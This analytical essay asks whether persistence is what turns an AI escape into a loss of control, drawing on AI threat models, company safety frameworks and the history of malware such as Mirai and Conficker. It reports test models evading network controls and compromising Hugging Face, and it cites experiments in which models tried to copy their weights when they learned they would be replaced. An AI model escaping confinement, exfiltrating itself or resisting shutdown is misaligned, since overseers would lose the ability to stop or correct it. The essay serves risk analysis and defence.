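# Is persistence the decisive step in AI escape and self-exfiltration?

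## What does it mean for an AI system to persist, and what would make that decisive?

Persistence is a computer security term for an intruder's ability to keep access to a computer through events that would normally end it, such as a restart, a changed password or a cleanup by the owner. Researchers who study how AI systems might escape human control have adopted the term. In most of their scenarios, an AI system gets out of the environment that confines it, copies itself, obtains computers to run on, and then keeps running there while people try to stop it. Many of these researchers consider the last step especially important. A system that comes back after someone restarts a server may be a much larger problem than one that disappears.

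In July 2026, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that OpenAI was testing got around the controls that kept them off the internet and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Whether persistence separates an incident like this from a loss of control depends on what persists and on what "decisive" means.

### The parts of an agent, and what is left when a run ends

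An AI agent is built around a model, which consists of its weights. These are the numbers that training produced, and they are stored in files. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows, and running the model does not change the weights.

A model alone only turns an input into an output. Engineers make it an agent by adding a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans an action, the harness carries it out and returns the outcome, and the model plans again. The paper uses a separate word, "scaffold", for the add-ons that supply tools and memory, but in looser usage "harness" covers both. The record of these turns is the session. The agent also needs a machine to run its commands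 on, often a container, which is an isolated part of a computer that an operator creates for one job and then destroys.

When a run ends, the weights stay in storage unchanged, but the running process stops and its working memory is lost. A disposable container is deleted along with its files. Whether the session survives depends on the design, as Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* illustrates. In an older arrangement, the harness ran in the same container as the code it executed, and "when the container dies, the run dies with it". In the company's newer service, the harness runs elsewhere and logs every model call, tool call and result. An operator can reconstruct the whole run from that log at any point, so losing the container is more like a pause in the run than the end of it.

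For persistence, the most important things an agent leaves behind are the changes it made outside its own container. A file on a shared server, a new user account or a password copied to another site all remain after the run ends. Stopping the agent doesn't undo these changes, and the people who stop it may not know there is anything to undo.

### Escape, self-exfiltration, self-replication and rogue deployment

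Four terms describe ways in which an agent can exceed its bounds, and writers often run them together.

Escape, in the narrow sense, means leaving the environment meant to confine the agent. Some authors use the term more broadly. In one threat model in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an agent escapes its developer's control, which may happen because people steal the model, because the agent schemes (covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend), or because the agent copies itself. Self-exfiltration is a narrower term for a model copying its own weights out of its developer's control.

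Self-replication means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to reproduce its weights, its application code and the software environment in which they run, without human supervision. The copy must be complete and functional, so transferring only the weights to an outside server does not qualify.

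The term "rogue deployment" comes from Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which applies it to any case where a model runs without the developer's safety measures. Examples include an AI secretly running a second instance of itself inside the datacentre and a thief running stolen weights. METR tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) uses the term for a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

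Suppose a company has an agent that repairs software inside a container in the company's own datacentre.

- The agent finds a gap in the network controls, reads a public web page and finishes its task. This is an escape and nothing more: no weights moved, and no copy exists.
- The company has given the agent a legitimate channel for uploading files to outside storage, and the agent sends the model's weights through it. This is self-exfiltration. The agent never broke out of its container, and if nobody runs the files there is no replica and no rogue deployment.
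- As part of a test, the company tells the agent to install a working copy of itself on a second company machine, and it succeeds unaided. This is self-replication, with full permission and with the weights still in the building.
- An employee in a hurry switches off the monitoring and starts another instance of the agent. This is a rogue deployment on Redwood Research's definition, although the AI did nothing to bring it about.

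The chain in the scenarios is therefore one route among several. A rogue deployment does not need weights to leave the datacentre, and an escape can be over in a minute. It also matters who starts the process. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes people deliberately releasing a self-copying agent from an agent copying itself on its own initiative, and notes that the second case faces further barriers. Evidence that an agent can copy itself when told to is relevant to both cases, but it does not show that an agent would do so without being told to.

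### Four senses of persistence

None of those four events implies that the agent will still be there tomorrow. Persistence is a separate property, and the word covers at least four versions of it.

| Sense | What carries on | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence on a machine | Presence on one computer, or an automatic return to it, after a restart or an attempted cleanup | Removing everything that restores the presence, or replacing the machine |
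| Persistence across sessions | Information, access or goals that one run passes to a later run through notes, memory or stored credentials | Deleting the notes and cancelling the credentials |
| Persistence through copies | A group of copies, although people remove individual ones | Removing copies faster than new ones appear |
| Task persistence | Effort on a hard task | A limit on time or computing power |

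Security engineers usually use the term for persistence on a machine. The standard definition comes from MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods. MITRE's *Persistence* defines the term as the techniques adversaries use to keep access to systems across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. This definition concerns the survival of the adversary's foothold, which may be a program or an altered setting that lets the adversary back in.

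Persistence across sessions has no close counterpart in older malware. Developers build much of it in deliberately, because customers want an assistant that remembers last week's work. Anthropic's reconstructable sessions, for example, are a product feature. Persistence becomes a problem when a run leaves a note for later runs in a place that nobody intended for that purpose. No program has to keep running in between, because a later run can read the note and continue.

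AI companies often use "persistence" to mean task persistence, the disposition to keep working on a hard problem. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quoted OpenAI's description of the main model in the July incident as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI was describing the model's stamina, but a security engineer could easily misread the phrase as a statement about malware. OpenAI uses the word in different senses in its technical report on the incident. It writes of a "persistent" unauthorised account on a server, of agentic systems that can "persist across tasks", and of persistence as a valuable trait in models, there meaning that they rarely gave up.

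A system can have either trait without the other. A simple program that relaunches itself at every start-up survives restarts but never attempts anything difficult, while an agent that works on one problem for twenty hours may leave no trace when its container closes. OpenAI warns that persistence in the sense of not giving up can amplify misalignment. A model that keeps trying after the permitted methods have failed has more opportunities to try forbidden ones. Task persistence is therefore worth studying as a possible cause of the other kinds, but a high score for it is not evidence that a system could survive removal.

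Re-entry means regaining access after removal, by the same route or a new one. An intruder can do this without having persisted anywhere. For example, if a company destroys every container after use but leaves a gap in its network controls open, the next agent can use the same gap. Eviction means removing an intruder and every route by which it could return. This takes more than deletion, and it is difficult mostly because it is hard to know which routes exist.

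### Contained incidents and loss of control

A contained incident is an unauthorised action, large or small, that the responsible people can stop and whose effects they can undo or limit. In most threat models, a loss of control is a state in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way, but its glossary uses the phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which is a weaker condition than impossibility.

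Other published definitions do not require permanence. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) compared existing definitions and found that they differ on, among other things, whether control can be recovered. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI speaks of people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The *Playbook* points out that a coding agent which wiped a company's production database against explicit instructions would arguably meet that description, although its owners easily regained control of it. The same event falls outside the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system.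 The least demanding of these definitions comes from an experiment described in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026), where loss of control meant an observable effect outside the agent's permitted scope. Across 1,800 runs, the effect appeared only when constraints were weakened and the agent had an opportunity to act. It disappeared once the experimenters restored the constraint, so a loss of control in this sense can be temporary.

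Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain and causes some harm, but less than about $1.4 billion in economic damage, a threshold they adapted from a US assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control is difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but containment is possible. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, with human extinction as the example. They sort events by severity and persistence, but they use "persistence" in another sense, to mean how hard it is to interrupt the course of the harm. Interrupting it includes stopping both the AI system and any process it has already started. A cascading power failure, for example, may continue for days after engineers have deleted the agent that triggered it. An AI system can also keep running after the harm it caused has ended.

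Whether persistence is necessary for loss of control depends partly on how loss of control is defined. If deleting a database counts, persistence is unnecessary. If loss of control means that AI systems keep operating while people cannot stop them, some form of persistence is already part of the definition, so calling it necessary tells us little unless we specify which kind.

### Four readings of "decisive"

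Someone who calls persistence the decisive step may mean that it is necessary for loss of control, that it is sufficient, that it is the last ability AI systems still lack, or that it is the best place for defenders to intervene. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, as the causes of a house fire show. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but far from sufficient, it is never the missing ingredient, and nobody protects a house by removing it. A lit match is unnecessary, since faulty wiring can also start a fire, but it is often the last thing missing, and keeping matches away from children is easy and effective.

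Bengio and colleagues come close to saying that persistence is necessary for loss of control. They list, among the abilities it would require, those that let AI systems continue to operate despite attempts to shut them down. This category is broad enough to include both replication to new hardware and offensive abilities that could deter people from trying to regain control, so the requirement is only that a system have some way to outlast opposition. Uuk and colleagues describe an exception even to this, passive loss of control, in which competitive pressure and trust lead people to hand over decisions until effective oversight becomes impractical. The system does not need to be able to survive removal, because nobody removes it. Even if persistence were necessary for loss of control, it would not follow that it is necessary for every AI catastrophe. Redwood Research describes cases, such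 as slow manipulation of public opinion, in which every safety measure stays in place but fails to catch the problem.

Among published work, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) comes closest to saying that persistence is sufficient. It states that once an AI can replicate reliably, shutting down servers becomes ineffective and permanent loss of control becomes possible. Reliable replication here includes spreading across infrastructure and adapting to obstacles without help, which is far more than surviving a restart. A copy on one forgotten server, with no money and no further access, has persisted in the full technical sense, but the server's owner can still delete it once someone finds it. Bengio and colleagues would add that no set of abilities is sufficient alone. The system must also be disposed to use them against human intentions, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it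 the chance.

The claim that persistence is the last missing ability may become true or false over time, because it assumes that AI systems already have the other abilities they need to escape. This is weaker than claiming that persistence alone would be enough. METR's assessment lends the weaker claim some support. METR judged that in February and March 2026, agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. Robustness in METR's sense includes withstanding monitoring and security measures, so concealment is part of it. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found persistence only in certain laboratory settings, but they also counted sustained autonomous operation among the abilities that systems lacked, which would make persistence one gap among several. Both findings could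 quickly become outdated. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to rise substantially within months.

The other three answers do not settle where defenders should intervene, because that also depends on how hard each step is to block. If persistence is necessary, blocking it completely would prevent every loss of control, but doing so may be impractical. If it is sufficient, defenders should act on an earlier step. A step that is neither necessary nor sufficient can still be the best place to act if most routes to loss of control pass through it and it is easy to block. Redwood Research makes this kind of argument about weights. Limiting how much data may leave a datacentre might make the theft of weights easy to detect. An unauthorised deployment inside the datacentre could be much harder to prevent, though people know where the building is and can switch it off.

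Whether persistence is necessary or sufficient for loss of control also depends on the kind of persistence. Persistence on a machine is not necessary even under the strict definition, because a group of copies could survive while its opponents wipe every computer in turn. Persistence through copies is the most likely to be sufficient, but it is also the hardest to achieve because, unlike leaving a note for the next session, it requires weights, hardware and money. Task persistence is neither necessary nor sufficient by definition, and AI companies train for it on purpose.

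## Why do threat models give persistence such weight?

Researchers who single out persistence mostly rely on the same argument, though few of them write it out in full. It has four premises.

1. Most incidents end because someone can stop the process.
2. A system that survives an attempt to stop it gains time.
3. Time allows it to make more copies, collect more resources and try more often.
4. Past some point, no single party can end it.

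If all four premises are true, the ability to survive a shutdown is what turns a contained incident into a loss of control. Premise 2 is nearly true by definition. The other three are empirical, and there is less evidence for the later ones.

### How well the premises hold up

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident supports the idea that incidents end because people can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused its research-cluster runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It could do this because the models were running on hardware it controlled.

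Someone has to notice the problem first, however. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since set a target of raising an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI can halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Nearly all of the delay is in noticing and deciding, so a system that hides well can gain time without having to survive a shutdown.

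The word "most" in the first premise is also hard to check. Incidents nobody noticed are missing from the record, and agents often stop without human intervention, for example because they finish, get stuck or use up their budget. If most incidents end that way, removing people's ability to intervene would change less than the argument implies.

A system that survives a shutdown gains calendar time, which may be of little use. A copy of a model's weights could sit on a forgotten backup disk for ten years and do nothing. The system has to be running to benefit from the time, and it needs more hardware to multiply. A program that returns after a restart has persistence on a machine, while the later premises are about persistence through copies. Someone who argues from the first kind of persistence to the second has to explain where the additional computers come from.

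Extra attempts can greatly increase a system's chance of success. Suppose a system has a one in twenty chance of passing an identity check. If its attempts are independent, twenty of them give it a 64% chance of passing at least once. In practice the attempts may not be independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and each failure may alert someone.

Whether a population of copies grows depends on how many new working copies each one sets up, on average, before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections. If the average is 1.2, a hundred copies become about 620 after ten rounds of replacement. If it is 0.8, they shrink to about 11. Time therefore favors the defenders unless the copies can replace themselves faster than people remove them.

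The fourth premise is the most speculative. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* contains a short version of it: defenders cannot contain a self-spreading agent at a single point, because they have to disable every copy. But even when no single party can remove every copy, several together might, such as five cloud companies whose servers host all the copies. The number of copies is also a poor guide to whether a single party can still remove them all. A dozen copies on machines that nobody watches could be harder to remove than ten thousand on servers rented from the same provider.

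### From a testing threshold to a threat model

The idea that time and copies make a system hard to control goes back at least to 2023, when the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team, which later became METR, tested early agents built on GPT-4 and Claude. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues named a cluster of four abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. The system must be able to earn money, use its resources to get more computing power, set up its weights and scaffolding on other machines and improve itself, and notice when a strategy is failing and switch to another.

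Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape off this list because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if somebody had leaked or stolen the weights. In that case, the system would not need to get past its developer.

They were mainly concerned with what evaluators could rule out. A test shows what an agent can do in a few hours under supervision. But if the agent can sustain and multiply itself, evaluators have to consider what it might do with years of runtime and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend money on making more copies, fine-tune themselves, build better scaffolding or perhaps train more advanced successors. Even unsophisticated crimes such as blackmail could do serious damage at that scale. They therefore treated ARA as a warning that test results no longer reliably showed how large the risk could be.

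Persistence on a machine had only a small part in this, as a minor step towards ARA. One of the twelve test tasks was to make an agent start again automatically when its virtual machine restarted. Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than ARA, and they were fairly confident that a system capable of ARA could do most or all of them. The agents of 2023 completed only the easiest tasks. The ability to switch strategies matters more to the argument, because it makes repeated attempts less likely to fail in the same way.

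In 2024 METR introduced the "rogue replication" threat model. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, METR treated autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. The 2023 definition did not mention evading shutdown.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) defines ARA more loosely, as the ability to create or maintain copies or variants of oneself in various circumstances, with no requirement to earn money or change strategy. A model that copies itself once in a laboratory could arguably meet this definition while falling far short of the 2023 one. Claims that AI systems have "achieved autonomous replication" are therefore hard to interpret unless the writer specifies which definition they are using.

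### How the International AI Safety Report reasons

Bengio and colleagues discuss three groups of abilities that a loss of control would require: undermining oversight, operating autonomously over long periods, and persistence. They include persistence because of how they define loss of control. If people could switch the system off, they could easily regain control, so the definition would not be met. The system must therefore be able to defeat a shutdown, either by replicating or by using offensive abilities against the people trying to stop it.

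They conclude that a system with either ability "could be difficult to contain". This is a cautious claim, and being difficult to contain does not by itself meet their definition of loss of control. They argue that loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities, in sequence, over a long time and in real environments. The abilities also support each other. A system that can evade monitoring faces fewer attempts to shut it down, and if it can also plan over long periods, it makes better use of the time it gains.

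Persistence also depends on opportunity. Bengio and colleagues note that a system with access to cloud infrastructure may be able to create new computing resources or move model weights, while a customer service chatbot has no such opportunity. The same model could therefore be much more likely to achieve persistence in one job than in another, depending on the permissions people give it.

In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues judged that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing identity checks to obtain cloud computing. They cited a laboratory study in which experimenters presented code and weights to a model as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. They still considered the gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence large. Some of their evidence predated the report, including replication-related test results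 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o.

This assessment predates the Hugging Face incident by five months. It also predates OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which announced on 1 September 2026 that the Astra model had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in many well-defended systems, without human direction at every stage. Offensive ability is one of the report's two routes to persistence, and the February judgement of that route is now out of date. Astra's result is much less informative about the other route, since a model can be excellent at finding security flaws and still be unable to pay for a server.

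### What happened to replication in company frameworks

Since 2023, AI companies have published frameworks that set out which abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will apply if a model has them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish one, and eleven others have followed. Replication has become less prominent in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks, although the argument above might lead one to expect the opposite.

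Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a scale of AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own safeguards. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* describes how three versions of the policy treated autonomous replication. In September 2023, the ability to replicate autonomously triggered the ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic reclassified it as a "checkpoint", which did not make those safeguards mandatory. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped it from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. In announcing that version, Anthropic (2026) said it aimed to reinforce what had worked, improve what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. These general aims do not explain why it changed its treatment of replication in particular. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), in effect since July, is built largely around a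 safety roadmap and published risk reports, with notes on the ASLs in an appendix.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split the original framework's Model Autonomy category into three. AI self-improvement became a "Tracked Category", meaning that OpenAI measures the ability and must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold. Long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) became "Research Categories", for which OpenAI committed to developing threat models and better tests, so ARA by itself no longer delays a release.

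OpenAI's stated reason was that the threat models for these two abilities were "not yet sufficiently mature", though it said they could qualify for tracking in the future. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harms must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI did not say which of these tests ARA had failed. The last test is close to the fourth premise of the argument for persistence. If OpenAI had been convinced that a replicating system would eventually become impossible to remove, ARA would have had a strong claim to meet that test.

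This framework also defines ARA in an unusual way. The definition now explicitly includes survival and resistance to shutdown, but OpenAI counts only cases in which these abilities, together with acquiring resources and committing crimes, cause severe harm "without also utilizing" an ability from a Tracked Category. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A system that survived by breaking into well-defended servers would probably fall under cybersecurity instead. This leaves a narrow category, so it's not surprising that OpenAI found it hard to build a detailed threat model for it.

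Although OpenAI's framework does not treat the ability to persist as a reason to delay a release, it does treat preventing persistence as a possible safeguard. To show that a misaligned model is safe to use, the company can argue that the model lacks "mechanisms to persist sufficiently to execute the harm".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the change in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He read OpenAI as saying that replication is not worrying enough unless someone can identify a specific risk that accompanies it. He thinks it is a mistake to defend only against moves one can describe in detail, especially with autonomous replication. The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. A company cannot test for a danger it has not specified, but a system that can keep running and adapting is dangerous partly because people cannot list in advance everything it might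 try.

OpenAI has since written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal obligations, and something like replication reappears in it. Its definition of loss of control includes being unable to shut down a model. One example of the highest risk tier is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity "against active countermeasures". OpenAI describes the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

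On 18 August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced that it would also "evolve" the *Preparedness Framework*. It described changes to monitoring, alignment and security but did not mention replication. When OpenAI classified Astra two weeks later, it still referred readers to the April 2025 version.

### Does the system need a reason to continue?

All four premises are about what a system can do, so one could accept all of them and still object that persistence only matters if the system has some reason to keep running. An agent that is indifferent to being switched off will not resist, however capable it is. Bengio and colleagues accept a version of this point, since they treat the propensity to use dangerous abilities as a separate condition for loss of control.

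The usual reply is that almost any unfinished task can give an AI a reason to keep running. If an agent has a thousand software bugs to fix and is switched off after four hundred, the other six hundred stay unfixed. The agent could therefore have a reason to avoid shutdown without fearing death or wanting to live. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals can make the same intermediate steps useful, including staying operational and gaining resources. *GPT 2030 and catastrophic drives four vignettes* describes a scenario in which a model trained to look for information that helps with its tasks develops a broader drive to acquire information, which leads it to acquire resources.

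That scenario is only an illustration, but there is some evidence for the reply. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that companies reinforce models for attacking problems aggressively by whatever means they can find. It quotes METR's finding that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on METR's hardest tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reviews more direct evidence. In one experiment, over half of the tested models attempted to replicate when the experimenters put them under operational pressure and gave them access to a computing cluster. In another, models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. These results show that models can behave this way in settings designed to bring it out, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

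The reply also has limits, because the agent with a thousand bugs has a reason to keep going only until it fixes the last one, which might take a day. Kinniment and colleagues were worried about years of runtime, which would require an open-ended goal or a continuing supply of tasks.

Moreover, the agent's reason for persisting is to get the bugs fixed, and it doesn't matter which run fixes them. Leaving a note for the next session would often be enough, and would be far easier than moving to rented hardware. The reply therefore supports persistence across sessions much better than persistence through copies. The evidence about cheating is ambiguous as well. 80,000 Hours adds that, more precisely, companies train models to convince people that the problem is solved. A model with that disposition could falsely report success and then have no further reason to persist.

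A model may not try to survive even when survival would help it finish a task. Developers can train it to put an instruction to stop ahead of whatever it is doing. How reliably this training works has to be tested for each model and cannot be inferred from the argument that a model must keep running to finish its task.

The objection is weakest when a person wants the system to persist. Bengio and colleagues point out that someone might design or instruct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be freer. The system then needs no goal beyond following instructions. Ordinary malware has always worked this way, and keeps coming back because its author wants it to.

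## What does the history of malware show about surviving removal?

People have been writing and deleting self-copying programs since the early 1970s. This history helps answer two questions in the argument for persistence: whether a program must survive a restart to last, and whether a program that nobody can completely remove is out of control. It can't show how an AI system would behave.

### Persistence as one tactic among many

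MITRE sorts the methods in its ATT&CK catalogue by tactic, meaning the intruder's immediate goal. Persistence is one tactic among several, alongside getting into a network and stealing data from it. Some intruders never need it. Someone who can copy the one database they want in an hour has little reason to arrange a way back in.

Persistence techniques fall into a few broad families. In one, the computer launches the intruder's program automatically when it starts up or when a user logs on. In another, the intruder creates new accounts or manipulates existing ones. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group linked to MITRE, lists both in its *TA0003 Persistence Mappings*. A later list from the Center also includes remote-access services, which many organisations run so that staff can work from home. Other techniques make changes below the operating system. Packetlabs' *A Deep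 Dive Into Persistence Techniques Used In Cyberattacks* mentions malware in firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's hardware.

Each family defeats a different kind of cleanup, so "surviving removal" always means surviving a particular attempt at removal. A program that starts automatically will run again after the computer restarts. An intruder with a valid account can still log in after every malicious file has been deleted, and altered firmware may remain after the operating system is reinstalled.

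### Mirai did not survive a restart

Mirai was a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself. In 2016 it infected cameras, video recorders and home routers and joined them into a botnet, a network of machines that an attacker controls. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, covers seven months of its activity. Mirai infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, with the number initially doubling about every 75 minutes. The botnet then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, with a brief peak of 600,000 in November. Its operators launched more than 15,000 attacks that flooded websites and online services with traffic.

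None of these infections survived a restart. Once Mirai was running on a device, it deleted its own file to make itself harder to find and continued only in memory, which also made it easy to remove.

A device cleared of Mirai could quickly become infected again if it went back online with its old password. *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*, an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, told owners to disconnect the device, reboot it and change its default password before reconnecting it. The original Mirai got in by trying a short list of factory passwords, so the usual weakness was a password, not a missing software patch. Patches mattered for a later variant that exploited a flaw in routers. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the attack, and infections fell.

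Sources disagree somewhat about how much the lack of persistence hurt Mirai. In The Register's *Mirai, Mirai, pwn them all, who's the greatest botnet on the whole?* (2017), the security consultant Ken Munro said it was the main reason Mirai botnets had shrunk. The article cites counts of 184,258 infected internet addresses in the year to July 2017 and 34,062 from July to September. Those periods differ in length, so the decline was probably less steep than it looks. Antonakakis and colleagues point to a different cause. Between September 2016 and February 2017, Telefónica Colombia's network lost 98.5% of its infected devices, and a few other networks had very large falls, which suggests that their operators acted against the worm. People reboot routers everywhere, so reboots alone wouldn't explain a decline concentrated in particular networks.

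Griffioen's *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* also supports Munro's view. The study used 7,500 decoy devices to record 300 million attempted infections. Rebooting a device erases Mirai, and the study found that Mirai and its variants would have died out if their operators had not kept starting new infections. Mirai's survival therefore depended on people, but not on the same people throughout. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, the three original authors pleaded guilty in 2017 and 2018, but the source code was already public and unrelated groups were running dozens of variants. In early 2025, Mirai-based attacks were still the third most common type of network-layer flooding attack that the internet company Cloudflare recorded.

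### VPNFilter and Conficker did

VPNFilter infected more than 500,000 routers in at least 54 countries from 2016 onwards, according to Schneier's *Router Vulnerability and the VPNFilter Botnet*. It could eavesdrop on a router's traffic and could destroy the router. Rebooting a router removed the last two of the malware's three stages, but researchers at Cisco Talos found that the first stage persisted, which was unusual for malware on such devices.

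The FBI nevertheless asked owners to reboot their routers. Morris (2018), in *FBI Says You Should Reboot Your Home Office Router*, explains that the bureau had reportedly seized a server that the attackers used to escalate the infection. A reboot would clear the later stages, and the first stage could no longer use that server to bring them back. In a statement quoted by Digital Trends, the FBI said that rebooting would "temporarily disrupt the malware" and help to identify infected devices. The first stage would survive the reboot, so an attacker who found another way to reach it could restore the later stages.

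Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from November 2008, had much stronger defences. It started automatically with the computer, disabled Windows updates and popular antivirus products, and blocked access to security websites. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, describe the contest for control of it. Every day, each infected machine tried to contact 250 newly generated web addresses. The attackers could send new instructions by registering any one of these, so the defenders had to block all 250.

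A coalition of companies and researchers, the Conficker Working Group, mostly managed to take over the addresses. It pointed them at a "sinkhole", a set of servers that record each infected machine's connection but send no commands. Small errors on two occasions in March 2009 let the attackers reach part of the botnet and install a new version. That version generated 50,000 addresses a day and could also pass updates directly between infected machines. In April the attackers used it to sell fake antivirus software, which close to a million people bought. They later abandoned the botnet.

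Six years after the takeover, nearly a million machines were still infected with Conficker. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year, halving about every year and a half. In many countries, it fell more slowly than people were replacing the old versions of Windows that Conficker could infect. Asghari and colleagues also compared countries with and without national cleanup campaigns and found no visible effect.

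Much of this survival seems to have come from neglect. Free removal tools existed, but two North American internet providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, while others caught the worm again soon after cleaning their machines. Some providers may also have decided that cleaning up a botnet that no one controlled was not worth the expense.

Conficker therefore literally fits the claim that, past some point, no single party can end a self-spreading program, because nobody could clean all the infected computers. But the outcome was far from loss of control, because blocking the attackers' orders had removed most of the danger even though the infections remained.

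Cutting off Conficker's orders had not removed all of the danger, because a machine that has had Conficker for years is probably open to other malware. Asghari and colleagues found that 15% of the addresses in GameOver Zeus, a more recent and more serious botnet, also appeared in the Conficker data. The overlap was 6% when they compared the lists day by day, which reduces errors from changing addresses. GameOver Zeus was also harder to take over. Asghari and colleagues call the attempt to sinkhole it a tug of war with the attackers, which suggests that cutting off a botnet's orders doesn't always work as well as it did with Conficker.

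### The epidemic threshold

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two IBM researchers, adapted a model of infectious disease to computer viruses in 1991. It shows how a program can last without holding on to any particular machine. In its simplest form, the model is a single equation:

dI/dt = βI(1 − I) − δI

Here I is the share of machines infected, β is the rate at which an infected machine spreads the program, and δ is the rate at which infected machines lose it. The term βI(1 − I) is the rate of new infections, and δI is the rate of removals. The first term includes 1 − I because trying to infect a machine that already has the program has no effect.

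When infections are rare, 1 − I is close to 1 and the infected share grows at a rate of about β − δ. The infection can therefore last only if β exceeds δ. If it does, growth slows as clean machines become scarce and stops when β(1 − I) equals δ, which happens at an infected share of 1 − δ/β. For example, if β is 0.3 a day and δ is 0.1 a day, the infected share settles at 1 − 0.1/0.3, or about 67%. If owners clean their machines more often and δ rises to 0.4 a day, the infection dies out. Once few infected machines remain, their number halves about once a week.

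Persistence on a machine lowers δ because restarts no longer remove the program. For example, if owners restart each machine every five days on average and other cleanup removes the program at a rate of 0.05 a day, δ is 0.25 a day for a program that runs only in memory and 0.05 for one that survives restarts.

| Spreading rate β (per day) | Final infected share, memory only | Final infected share, survives restarts |
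|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% (dies out) | 50% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |

The slow program dies out if it can't survive restarts and infects half of all machines if it can. Surviving restarts makes little difference to the fast program, which reinfects machines almost as soon as they restart. In its first hours, Mirai spread much faster than anything in the table. It doubled every 75 minutes, a growth rate of about 13 a day, so rebooting could have stopped that growth only if owners had rebooted every infected device roughly every two hours.

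In *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), Kephart and White reported that only a small fraction of known viruses had appeared in real incidents, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold, meaning they were removed faster than they spread.

### How far the model holds

The equation treats every machine as equally likely to infect every other. Real networks are more uneven, and Draief and Massoulie show in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that a network's shape changes the threshold. In their model, cured machines become immune, and a small outbreak stays small if the cure rate divided by the infection rate along each link is greater than the network's "spectral radius", a measure of how well connected it is. The spectral radius is ten if every machine has ten links. It is also ten if the only links are between one central machine and a hundred others,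 although the average machine then has only about two links. A few very well-connected machines can therefore sustain a program that would otherwise die out.

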